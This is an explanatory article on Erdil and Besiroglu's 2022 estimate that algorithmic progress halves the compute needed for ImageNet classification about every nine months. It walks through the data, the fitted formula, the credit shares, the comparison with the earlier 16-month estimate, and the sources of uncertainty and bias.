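# Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress in computer vision

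## What did the paper measure, and from what data?

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed to train an image classifier about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Both worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. They studied the decade beginning in 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and drew many researchers to deep learning.

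Erdil and Besiroglu posted the first version of the paper on 10 December 2022. Two days later, Epoch published their summary of it under a different title, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022). In the summary, they attributed roughly 45% of progress in image classification to larger compute budgets, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. The fourth version of the paper, from August 2023, added a warning against extrapolating the statistical model. The summary has a similar note under its main chart.

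### The terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are mostly single multiplications or additions. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its standard version, ImageNet-1k, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a model's first guess is the correct label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63%, and by 2022 the best models had passed 90%.

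A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, fitted one to published ImageNet results and found that compute grows as roughly the ninth power of performance. By that formula, halving the error rate takes about 500 times as much compute, which is one reason to ask how much of the improvement on ImageNet came from something other than more compute.

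Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute or data. The natural measure is the size of that reduction, so a new method that reaches an old score with a quarter of the FLOP is four times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some base year. A laboratory with ten times the FLOP and methods four times as efficient therefore has forty times the effective compute. The doubling time is how long better algorithms take to double effective compute, or equivalently to halve the compute needed for fixed performance. A doubling time of nine months is a factor of about 2.5 a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten.

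Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month figure is for compute-augmenting progress, meaning better algorithms that have the same effect as a larger compute budget. They separately estimated data-augmenting progress, which has the same effect as a larger training set.

### Why the source of progress matters

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so people can eventually reach it on hardware that was once inadequate. If all progress came from faster chips and bigger budgets, anyone whose hardware stayed the same would stay at the same level of capability. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy falls to a sixteenth in three years. It falls to only a little over a third at the slow end of the confidence interval, and to about a five-hundredth at the fast end. This range is wide enough to change plans that depend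 on the cost of AI.

OpenAI has compared the effect to inflation in reverse. The same amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012, so by this analogy one should adjust compute for its year, as one does dollars.

The question also bears on proposals to pause the largest training runs. Commenting on the copy of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader argued that a permanent ban on runs beyond the current size would at best double the time until advanced AI, because researchers improve algorithms mostly through small experiments, which the ban would still allow. Another reader replied that algorithmic progress itself depends on compute, which researchers use for trial and error, so a breakdown of past gains cannot predict what happens once compute stops growing. The second reader is right about this limit of the breakdown, since compute budgets grew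 throughout the period Erdil and Besiroglu studied. But that does not settle whether small experiments would be enough to keep algorithms improving.

### The 2020 measurement

The main earlier attempt was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. They calculated how much compute each later design needed to match AlexNet's performance, which they measured as 79.1% top-5 accuracy. They took open-source versions of well-known networks, mostly the example models that come with the PyTorch programming library, and trained them with few changes to the suggested settings. For each network, they multiplied the FLOP per training image by the number of images in an epoch (one full pass through the training set) and by the number of epochs the network took to match AlexNet.

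The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which Hernandez and Brown translated into a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The networks that held the efficiency record got there in different ways:

| Network | Total saving over AlexNet | Share from cheaper epochs | Share from fewer epochs |
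|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44-fold | 2-fold | 22-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25-fold | 5.5-fold | 4.5-fold |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21-fold | 5.5-fold | 3.8-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | 11-fold | 1.35-fold | 8.2-fold |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3-fold | 0.38 (a loss) | 11-fold |

GoogLeNet used more compute per epoch than AlexNet but less in total, because it needed far fewer epochs. For EfficientNet, the last model in the trend, Hernandez and Brown relied on training figures that its developers sent them.

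The estimated 44-fold gain depends partly on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. A smoother schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in their final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown nonetheless thought that 44 was more likely too low than too high as a measure of progress in the field, because it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so they had nothing to compare it with.

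They also estimated the growth in effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and efficiency at AlexNet's level of performance grew 25-fold. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, which they called more speculative than the rest of their work.

Erdil and Besiroglu's main objection was that the estimate depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. Hernandez and Brown had worried about this too, and got a doubling time of 17 months in a quick check at the accuracy level of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015.

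### Hardware and software elsewhere in computing

Erdil and Besiroglu found that algorithms matter about as much as hardware. They list several earlier findings like it, which make the result less surprising.

The cleanest measurements come from experiments that swap old and new parts. Thorsten Koch and colleagues ran new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones, for two kinds of optimisation problem. Over about twenty years, hardware became some 20 times faster. Algorithms gave a further speed-up of about nine times for linear programs and about 50 times for mixed-integer programs, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Together, hardware and algorithms made solving mixed-integer programs about a thousand times faster. This is the low end of the range in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which puts the combined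 speed-up for the best mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s at a thousand to a million times.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared how much algorithms and hardware had contributed to progress in SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. They ran modern solvers on twenty-year-old hardware and twenty-year-old solvers on modern hardware, and found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They conceded that the two can't be entirely separated, since programmers write algorithms to exploit new hardware features and engineers design chips for the algorithms in use.

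For chess, by contrast, one study by Tom Adamczewski found hardware roughly twice as important as software. AI Impacts, which collects evidence on the pace of AI, attributes about half of chess progress to hardware but calls the estimates very noisy. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six areas of computing found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

All of this evidence has a selection problem, because people measure progress where there has been some. Grace advised treating the survey's estimates as optimistic for that reason. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found that around half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all. The precedents make a large algorithmic contribution to image classification plausible, but they are little help in estimating its exact size.

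One precedent comes from computer vision. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, then added modern techniques one at a time. The error rate fell by about 60% with the same training images. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as a gain without additional compute, which is slightly too generous, because the improved version took almost four times as long to train.

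### The models in the dataset

Erdil and Besiroglu worked from results that other researchers had already published, rather than retraining networks as Hernandez and Brown did, so their estimate is observational. The estimate required each model's year, number of training images, training compute and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

Erdil and Besiroglu started from the data of Thompson and colleagues, who had reviewed 1,058 research papers in five areas of deep learning to see how performance depends on computing power. Thompson and colleagues had also added a simple time trend to their ImageNet formula and found that three years of better algorithms improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute. That is a doubling time of about eleven months, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's nine, though it came from a cruder model and an earlier form of the dataset.

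Erdil and Besiroglu extended the collection and reported 124 models, but it is unclear whether they counted before or after extending it. In their post *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they write "over a hundred". They chose ImageNet-1k more for its long history than for its quality. In the comments on the post, one of them called it "just a bad benchmark" for computer vision and explained that better benchmarks were too recent to have scores for older models. More than half of the models were trained on exactly the same images, which limits what the dataset can show about the role of training data.

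Erdil and Besiroglu included at most the three best models from any one paper. They left out re-implementations of earlier models because they found the reported performance unreliable and because a re-implementation can benefit from newer software without anyone noticing. Hernandez and Brown, who relied on re-implementations, suspected that their copy of AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original. Erdil and Besiroglu also left out models found by neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best, because they thought such models probably scale differently from others. EfficientNet came from a search of this kind, so the rule would exclude the network that sets the end point of Hernandez and Brown's trend.

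### Working out the training compute

Most papers on image classifiers do not report how much compute training took. Thompson and colleagues had therefore used substitutes, such as the number of operations in a single pass through the network. Erdil and Besiroglu needed the total training compute, so they estimated it with two methods that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes in detail.

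The first method counts operations:

Training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of epochs × number of examples

In a forward pass, the network turns one image into a guess. In the backward pass that follows, the training program calculates how to adjust the network. This takes two calculations per layer, each requiring about as many operations as that layer's part of the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, which gives the factor of three for the two together. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. With 1.28 million images and 90 epochs, the formula implies about 1.4 billion operations per forward pass.

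The second method starts from the machines:

Training compute = training time × number of processors × peak FLOP per second × utilisation rate

Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed. The utilisation rate is the share of that speed the chip reaches, and it is always well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developers reported about 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

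Where they had no better information, Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 30% hardware utilisation. Epoch AI's guide recommends 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, and Epoch's tests of image networks on single chips found anything from 30% to 75%. A compute estimate based on the 30% assumption could therefore be too low by a factor of two or more. That error is large for a single model but small compared with the range of the dataset, in which ImageGPT used about 17,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. An error that changed over time would distort the trend, and Epoch AI reports that utilisation at leading laboratories was improving rapidly.

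## How does the model arrive at nine months?

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to all the networks in their dataset. The formula predicts a network's top-1 accuracy from its year, its training compute and the number of images in its training set. The nine-month figure comes from the ratio of two of the fitted numbers.

### The formula

The predicted accuracy P is the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

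P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α1 + αYear × (Year − 2012) + αcompute × log(compute)

D = β1 + βYear × (Year − 2012) + βdata × log(data)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural. Compute is the training FLOP divided by AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17, and data is the number of training images divided by AlexNet's 1.28 million. Both logarithms are therefore zero for AlexNet, and only α1 and β1 remain.

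The formula multiplies the two terms, so accuracy can't exceed either one. If σ(D) is 0.86, no amount of compute can raise accuracy above 86%, because σ(C) never exceeds 1.

The model represents compute-augmenting progress with αYear and data-augmenting progress with βYear. Both are residuals, so any improvement over time that compute and data don't explain counts as algorithmic progress.

In C, a year of progress and an increase in compute add up, so a year of progress is worth the same multiple of compute for a tiny network as for a huge one. One of the two authors told a reader on LessWrong that they had assumed this rather than inferred it from the data. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant yearly rate. They would have preferred to estimate each year separately, but they had too few networks, and most of those were recent.

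The accuracies of real networks scatter around the prediction, so the full model includes a noise term. The fitted noise corresponds to a typical error of about three percentage points at AlexNet's accuracy and one point at 90% accuracy.

### The link to scaling laws

The formula looks unlike the usual scaling laws but behaves much like one. The law that Erdil and Besiroglu had in mind comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text:

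Loss = E + A/(parameters)^α + B/(training tokens)^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The next term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the last is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, counted in tokens (word pieces).

When x is large, σ(x) is close to 1 − e^−x. Putting this into the ImageNet formula, and ignoring the small product of the two remainders, gives the error rate:

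1 − P ≈ A/(compute)^αcompute + B/(data)^βdata

Here A is e^−(α1 + αYear × (Year − 2012)), and B has the same form with the data coefficients. A and B therefore shrink each year as algorithms improve, whereas they are constants in the language-model law. Erdil and Besiroglu used compute where Hoffmann and colleagues had used the number of parameters, because compute fitted their data better.

They also left out E, so in their model accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited compute and data. That is probably slightly wrong, since perhaps 1–2% of ImageNet's images are mislabeled, but the omission matters little for a question about the past decade.

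The approximation is poor for weak networks. At AlexNet's level, it gives an accuracy of 42%, while the full formula gives 61%. This doesn't affect the estimate, which uses the full formula.

A later correction to the language-model law does not undermine the ImageNet model either, because that model uses the law's general form but none of its numbers. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their exponent for training data was 0.37, compared with the original 0.28.

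### Fitting the numbers

The dataset was small for a model with seven unknowns, including the size of the noise, so very different sets of values fitted the data about equally well. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to resampled versions of the data without further constraints, the data coefficients took unrealistic values about 5% of the time.

Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added priors, which are assumptions about plausible values made before seeing the data. Each prior was a bell curve centred on zero, which penalised large coefficients. They chose the widths of the curves by leaving out one network at a time and checking how well the model predicted it. The priors pull both αYear and αcompute towards zero. Since the doubling time depends on the ratio of the two, it isn't obvious whether the priors lengthen or shorten it.

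| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| α1 | Compute term for AlexNet's compute and 2012 methods | 0.889 |
| αYear | Yearly rise in the compute term from better algorithms | 0.159 |
| αcompute | Rise in the compute term per unit of log compute | 0.154 |
| β1 | Data term for AlexNet's training set and 2012 methods | 1.783 |
| βYear | Yearly rise in the data term from better algorithms | 0.019 |
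| βdata | Rise in the data term per unit of log data | 0.063 |

The estimate of αYear is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the estimate of βYear is not, so the data are compatible with no data-augmenting progress.

For AlexNet's inputs in 2012, C is 0.889 and D is 1.783. The compute term σ(C) is 0.71 and the data term σ(D) is 0.86, so their product gives a predicted accuracy of about 61%. AlexNet actually scored about 63%. If the year changes to 2021 while compute and the number of images stay the same, C rises by 9 × 0.159 to 2.320 and D by 9 × 0.019 to 1.954. The compute term becomes 0.91 and the data term 0.88, which raises the predicted accuracy to about 80%, with nearly all of the gain coming through the compute term.

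### From the coefficients to a doubling time

Taking αcompute outside a bracket turns the expression for C into:

C = α1 + αcompute × [log(compute) + (αYear/αcompute) × (Year − 2012)]

The bracket is the logarithm of effective compute. Better algorithms add αYear/αcompute to it every year, and a doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.693. The doubling time in years is therefore:

ln 2 × αcompute/αYear = 0.693 × 0.154/0.159 ≈ 0.67

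That is about 8.1 months. The published figure is slightly longer because Erdil and Besiroglu used a bootstrap. They refitted the model to many resampled datasets, computed a doubling time from each, and took the mean, which was 8.95 months. The distribution of doubling times has a long upper tail, which raises the mean.

The paper also gives the pace as 100.96% a year. This is a logarithmic rate, the ratio αYear/αcompute, and it means that effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.0096, or about 2.7, each year, though it is easy to misread as one doubling a year. Elsewhere in the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu convert Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time into 68.2% a year, which is an ordinary growth rate. The equivalent logarithmic rate is 52%.

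| Doubling time | Logarithmic rate per year | Factor per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.08 | 8.0 | 0.90 |
| 8.1 months | 1.03 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| 9 months | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 16 months | 0.52 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| 25 months | 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

Later work quotes the nine-month figure in several of these units. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.92 a year, and Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses 0.4 OOM a year.

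### Dividing the credit

A doubling time measures how fast algorithms improved, but not how much of the gain in accuracy they account for. The formula is curved, so the same improvement adds fewer points of accuracy when a network is closer to its ceiling. How much of the gain an input accounts for therefore depends on the order in which one adds the inputs.

Suppose that between 2012 and 2021 methods improved as estimated and compute grew 1,000-fold, with the number of images unchanged. The formula predicts these accuracies:

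| | AlexNet's compute | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 methods | 61% | 75% |
| 2021 methods | 80% | 85% |

The total gain is 24 points. If the better algorithms are added first, they contribute 19 points and compute contributes the remaining 5. If compute is added first, it contributes 14 points and the algorithms contribute 10. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages each input's contribution over every possible order. This credits algorithms with about 14.4 points, or 60% of the gain, and compute with 9.6 points, or 40%.

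The method is attractive because the shares always add up to the whole, but they are still a convention for splitting a joint effect. In this example, going back to 2012 methods while keeping the extra compute would lose 10 points of accuracy, which is 41% of the gain rather than 60%.

Erdil and Besiroglu did the same for eleven pairs of well-known networks, using three inputs, which can be ordered in six ways. The table lists six pairs that show the range of results. ResNeXt-101 is a successor to ResNet-50, and BiT-L and ViT-e are later, much larger networks that were also trained on more images. The columns "through compute" and "through data" split the algorithms' share into compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress.

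| Pair | Algorithms | Through compute | Through data | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 59.7% | 5.2% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 36.0% | 5.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 27.7% | 6.4% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 20.5% | 4.4% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
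| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 24.2% | 6.1% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Across all the pairs, algorithms account for 25% to 71% of the improvement. The even split between algorithms and compute in Epoch's summary applies to the long comparisons, from AlexNet to the largest networks. Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points barely changes the shares. By that measure, algorithms account for 40.2% of the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-e, compute for 42.6% and data for 17.2%.

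Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. The shares support this, but they don't show that algorithmic progress slowed, because the model assumes the same rate in every year. The shift in shares mostly reflects how much compute and data grew between the networks in each pair.

Compute-augmenting progress explains between 4 and 11 times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting progress. Epoch AI's summary puts it at "more than 75%" of all algorithmic progress. Better algorithms multiplied effective compute by about 2.7 a year and effective data by about 1.5. The gap in their contributions is larger than these rates alone suggest because a given percentage increase in data raises the score much less than the same increase in compute (βdata is only 0.063). The conclusion that algorithms mainly save compute is only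 as reliable as the estimates for data, which rest on the minority of networks with larger training sets.

### Why nine months and not sixteen

The 95% interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the two estimates do not formally conflict, but they imply very different amounts of progress. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a halving every nine months would cut the compute needed about 650-fold, while Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold cut.

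Erdil and Besiroglu mainly blame the choice of accuracy level. If the target is easy, bigger compute budgets soon bring even old designs within reach of it, and algorithms seem to matter less. If it is hard, an old design might need almost unlimited compute, and algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target by later standards. (The paper gives it as 36.7%, which is AlexNet's error rate.) To show how much the target matters, they used their own model to calculate how quickly the compute needed for various accuracies halves:

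| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

The halving time falls by about seven months from the top row of the table to the bottom, a more than tenfold drop, and about two-thirds of that drop comes in the last row. But harder accuracy targets can't explain most of the difference between nine and sixteen months. The model gives a halving time of 7.72 months for 60% accuracy, less than half of what Hernandez and Brown measured at AlexNet's 63%, even though 60% is slightly easier to reach. Their rough check at ResNet-50's level also supports this, since the harder target gave 17 months rather than a shorter time.

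The sudden fall at 88% probably comes from the data term's ceiling on accuracy. With AlexNet's number of training images, the ceiling is about 86% in 2012 and 88% in 2021. For a target just below the ceiling, σ(C) must be almost 1, which takes an enormous amount of compute. A slight rise in the ceiling then removes most of that requirement. Erdil and Besiroglu do not give the number of images behind their table, but the point estimates with AlexNet's training set and 2021 methods give similar halving times of 7.7, 7.5, 6.9 and 5.9 months for the first four rows. On the same assumptions, no amount of compute reaches 88% until 2023, and just after that the required compute falls from infinity. The figure of 0.67 months is therefore better read as a product of the formula than as a measurement of progress on hard targets. It also depends on the coefficient βYear, which is not statistically distinguishable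 from zero.

Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation is that re-implementations of old networks run on modern software libraries such as cuDNN, which supplies fast versions of standard neural-network operations for graphics chips. Hernandez and Brown's re-implementations would have had this advantage, so their comparison would leave out part of the progress.

This is less convincing than it sounds, because both studies count operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time. Hernandez and Brown list better chip software among the gains their figure leaves out. Such gains could affect the nine-month estimate only where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred compute from training time. There, if a chip's real utilisation was above the assumed 30%, the network used more FLOP than they recorded and looks more efficient than it was. Better initial settings in the copy of AlexNet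 are a better reason to think the 44-fold figure is too low, since they can reduce the FLOP the old design needs.

A more likely source of the gap is that newer methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a paper on language models, treats the saving as a function of the amount of compute and warns that part of its apparent growth over time can come from larger scale. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula cannot capture this effect, because a year of progress always multiplies compute by the same factor. If the effect is strong, some of the steady yearly progress in their model is really an advantage of new designs at large scale, and the model would understate the compute those designs need to match AlexNet.

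Erdil and Besiroglu knew of the problem and noted that a miniature vision transformer, a modern design, did badly when Andrej Karpathy gave it only as much compute as the 1989 digit-reading network. They therefore preferred to compare networks at the scales their designers had chosen. On LessWrong, one of them added that techniques for training large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 17 months at ResNet-50's accuracy counts somewhat against this explanation, which predicts faster progress at higher accuracy. But that estimate covered only four years and two designs, and both accuracy levels Hernandez and Brown used are far below those of the largest networks in the 2022 dataset.

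## How far can the nine-month figure be trusted?

The unrounded 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months. Compounded over nine years, the two ends imply very different histories:

| Doubling time | Gain in efficiency over nine years |
|---|---|
| 25.4 months | 19-fold |
| 9 months | 4,100-fold |
| 3.55 months | 1.4-billion-fold |

The fast end of the range is impossible if taken literally. AlexNet's training used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and a 1.4-billion-fold gain would reduce that to about 330 million operations, fewer than AlexNet uses to classify a single image. The slow end also looks doubtful, because Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain in only seven years.

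### Why the interval is so wide

Very different sets of coefficients fit the small dataset almost equally well, so the fitting program jumped between them in 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets, depending on the version of the model. This inflated the standard errors. Erdil and Besiroglu report that their priors stopped the jumping, but the estimates still had lopsided distributions with more than one peak. The published 95% interval for αYear, the coefficient for yearly progress, is 0.028 to 0.212, whereas a bell curve with the published standard error would give about 0.07 to 0.25. The low end matters most because the doubling time is inversely proportional to αYear, so values near zero imply very long doubling times.

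The intervals for the coefficients come from only 100 resampled datasets, so their ends depend on a few extreme results. Erdil and Besiroglu call the intervals 90% in the text but 95% in the table.

Their main result has a similar mismatch. They report that effective compute grows by 24.6% to 215% a year, which converts to a doubling time of 3.9 to 34 months, but the doubling time they report is 3.55 to 25.4 months. A single set of resampled datasets would have given matching intervals, so the two probably come from separate runs. If so, the upper bound on the doubling time differed by more than eight months between runs.

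The bootstrap measures only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. It assumes the formula is correct, including the constant yearly rate, which Erdil and Besiroglu say their data are too poor to check.

### Separating time from compute

Compute budgets grew throughout the decade, so a network from 2020 usually had both better methods and more compute than one from 2014. If every network had used exactly the typical compute for its year, no statistical analysis could have separated the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

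Suppose compute had grown steadily, by 1,000-fold over nine years. With the published coefficients, the compute term C would rise by 0.277 a year, with 0.159 coming from better methods and 0.118 from extra compute. The data would determine only the total, not how it divides between the two. Raising αcompute to 0.229, the top of its published interval, would fit equally well if αYear fell to 0.101, and the doubling time would then be 19 months. Lowering αcompute to 0.075, the bottom of its interval, and raising αYear to compensate would give a doubling time of 3 months.

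Some networks used unusually much or little compute for their year, and the estimate depends on them to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. One of the two authors confirmed this on LessWrong when a reader asked about it. The reader also asked whether compute and algorithms are substitutes or complements, meaning whether better algorithms can simply replace compute or are worth more to someone who has a lot of it. The formula treats them as substitutes. The author expected some complementarity, but thought it would be noticeable only when one input was extremely large relative to the other. Most developers keep the two in a similar balance, and near that balance the competing formulas give almost the same predictions. The author therefore advised against using the model for networks with unusual combinations of compute, data and methods, even though the estimate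 itself depends on networks with unusual compute for their year.

The evidence on data is even weaker, because more than half of the networks share one training set. Developers first trained most of the others on a larger, more varied collection and then adjusted them on ImageNet-1k, which isn't the same as having more ImageNet-1k photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu tried adding a term for how well training on one collection carries over to another, but it did not improve the model. Since accuracy is the product of the data and compute terms, a mistake about data can also distort the estimate for compute.

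On LessWrong, one of the authors said that some ImageNet images are mislabelled and that even more could reasonably belong to several classes, although networks do much better than chance on those. The author thought these flaws mattered little within the range of the data but would not trust the model outside it, mainly because the dataset of networks is small and the networks are so similar.

### Developers differ within a year

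The formula has a single time trend, which amounts to assuming that laboratories publishing in the same year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined what happens when this assumption is false in Epoch's 2024 estimate for language models, which also has a single time trend.

If differences in quality had nothing to do with scale, they would only add noise. But developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller trials, so the two are probably related. The bias can go either way:

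- If developers with better methods also use more compute, the fit attributes part of their advantage to compute. Compute then looks too powerful and algorithmic progress looks too slow.
- If developers with better methods use less compute, because they can lead without it, compute looks too weak and algorithmic progress looks too fast.

Whitfill ran simulations using the real years and dataset sizes of the language models, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate fell to 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and rose to 93% when it was −0.5. A true doubling time of about 18 months could therefore appear as 50 months or as 9. Whitfill cautions that the size of these errors depends on how much quality varies between developers, which the simulation had to assume.

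A cruder check gives a larger error. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the exponent for training data at about 0.37, while the language-model study estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so the study may have overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the study, conceded in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

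The same argument applies directly to ImageNet. If a network's methods are better than its year's average, the difference ends up in the formula's noise term, and any correlation between that noise and compute biases αcompute. An error in αcompute then causes an opposite error in αYear, as in the 1,000-fold example, so the two errors compound in the doubling time.

It is hard to say whether nine months is too long or too short. Some of the largest image networks came from Google, which had strong researchers as well as large budgets, and this would make the figure too long. Publication probably has the opposite effect, because a small network is worth a paper only if its methods are unusually good, while a huge one can set a record with ordinary methods.

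### Savings that grow with scale

The nine-month figure also means something different if newer methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Erdil and Besiroglu credit the researcher Paul Christiano with raising this problem, and explain it with an analogy from programming. Suppose one program takes N² steps to process N items and another takes 1,000 × N. The first is faster below 1,000 items, and the second is faster above that, by a growing margin. People with small computers would sensibly use the first program and switch once their computers could handle larger problems. The switch would look like algorithmic progress even if both programs had always existed.

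Erdil and Besiroglu compared networks at their published scales, so their estimate applies to developers whose compute was growing. A developer whose compute stayed at AlexNet's level may have gained much less from better algorithms.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tested the idea on language models. Epoch's estimate implied that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Published results on other improvements accounted for less than another tenfold. They also found that four changes whose separate gains multiply to 3.4-fold improved efficiency only 1.3-fold when combined.

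They then compared two whole designs. One was the transformer, which today's language models use, and the other was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which it replaced. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted a scaling law to each. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage widened. Ho gives these figures for the gap:

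| Training compute | Saving from using a transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6.3-fold |
| 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26-fold |
| 10^23 FLOP (extrapolated) | over 20,000-fold |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, given how compute actually grew. Scale-dependent improvements contribute a factor of 2,700, mostly from the move to transformers and the rest from a better balance between model size and training data. By Tadepalli's calculation, this leaves only a 2.6-fold gain that does not depend on scale, or about 9% a year, a doubling time of nearly eight years.

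*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses a hypothetical example to show how one switch can look like steady progress. In the example, transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. If everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, a comparison with LSTMs would show another tenfold "algorithmic" gain by 2025. One reader objected that Epoch's dataset includes many models of different sizes from after 2018, so the fit should show no progress if later models were no better at equal compute. The objection is right in principle, but the reader also granted that time and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

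Progress is slower at a fixed scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same experiments to compare progress from 2017 to 2025 with and without growing compute. The doubling time is about 7 months along the actual path and about 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, roughly twice what AlexNet used. Most of the gain at fixed compute still comes from a single change, the switch to transformers. A follow-up, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at fixed data and model size at around 1.6-fold a year, a doubling time of about 18 months.

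Ho points out that these results come from small experiments. The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the headline gain requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slope matter a great deal over that distance. Between the two measured points, the transformer's advantage grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If that rate continued, the compute saving at 10^23 FLOP would be about 14,000-fold, but an exponent of 0.35 would give 5,000-fold and 0.5 would give nearly 50,000-fold.

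Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech, which provides some support from a domain other than text. Published results do little to help check the size of the effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common scale of capability, could not test for scale dependence because it had too few starting models across different orders of magnitude of compute.

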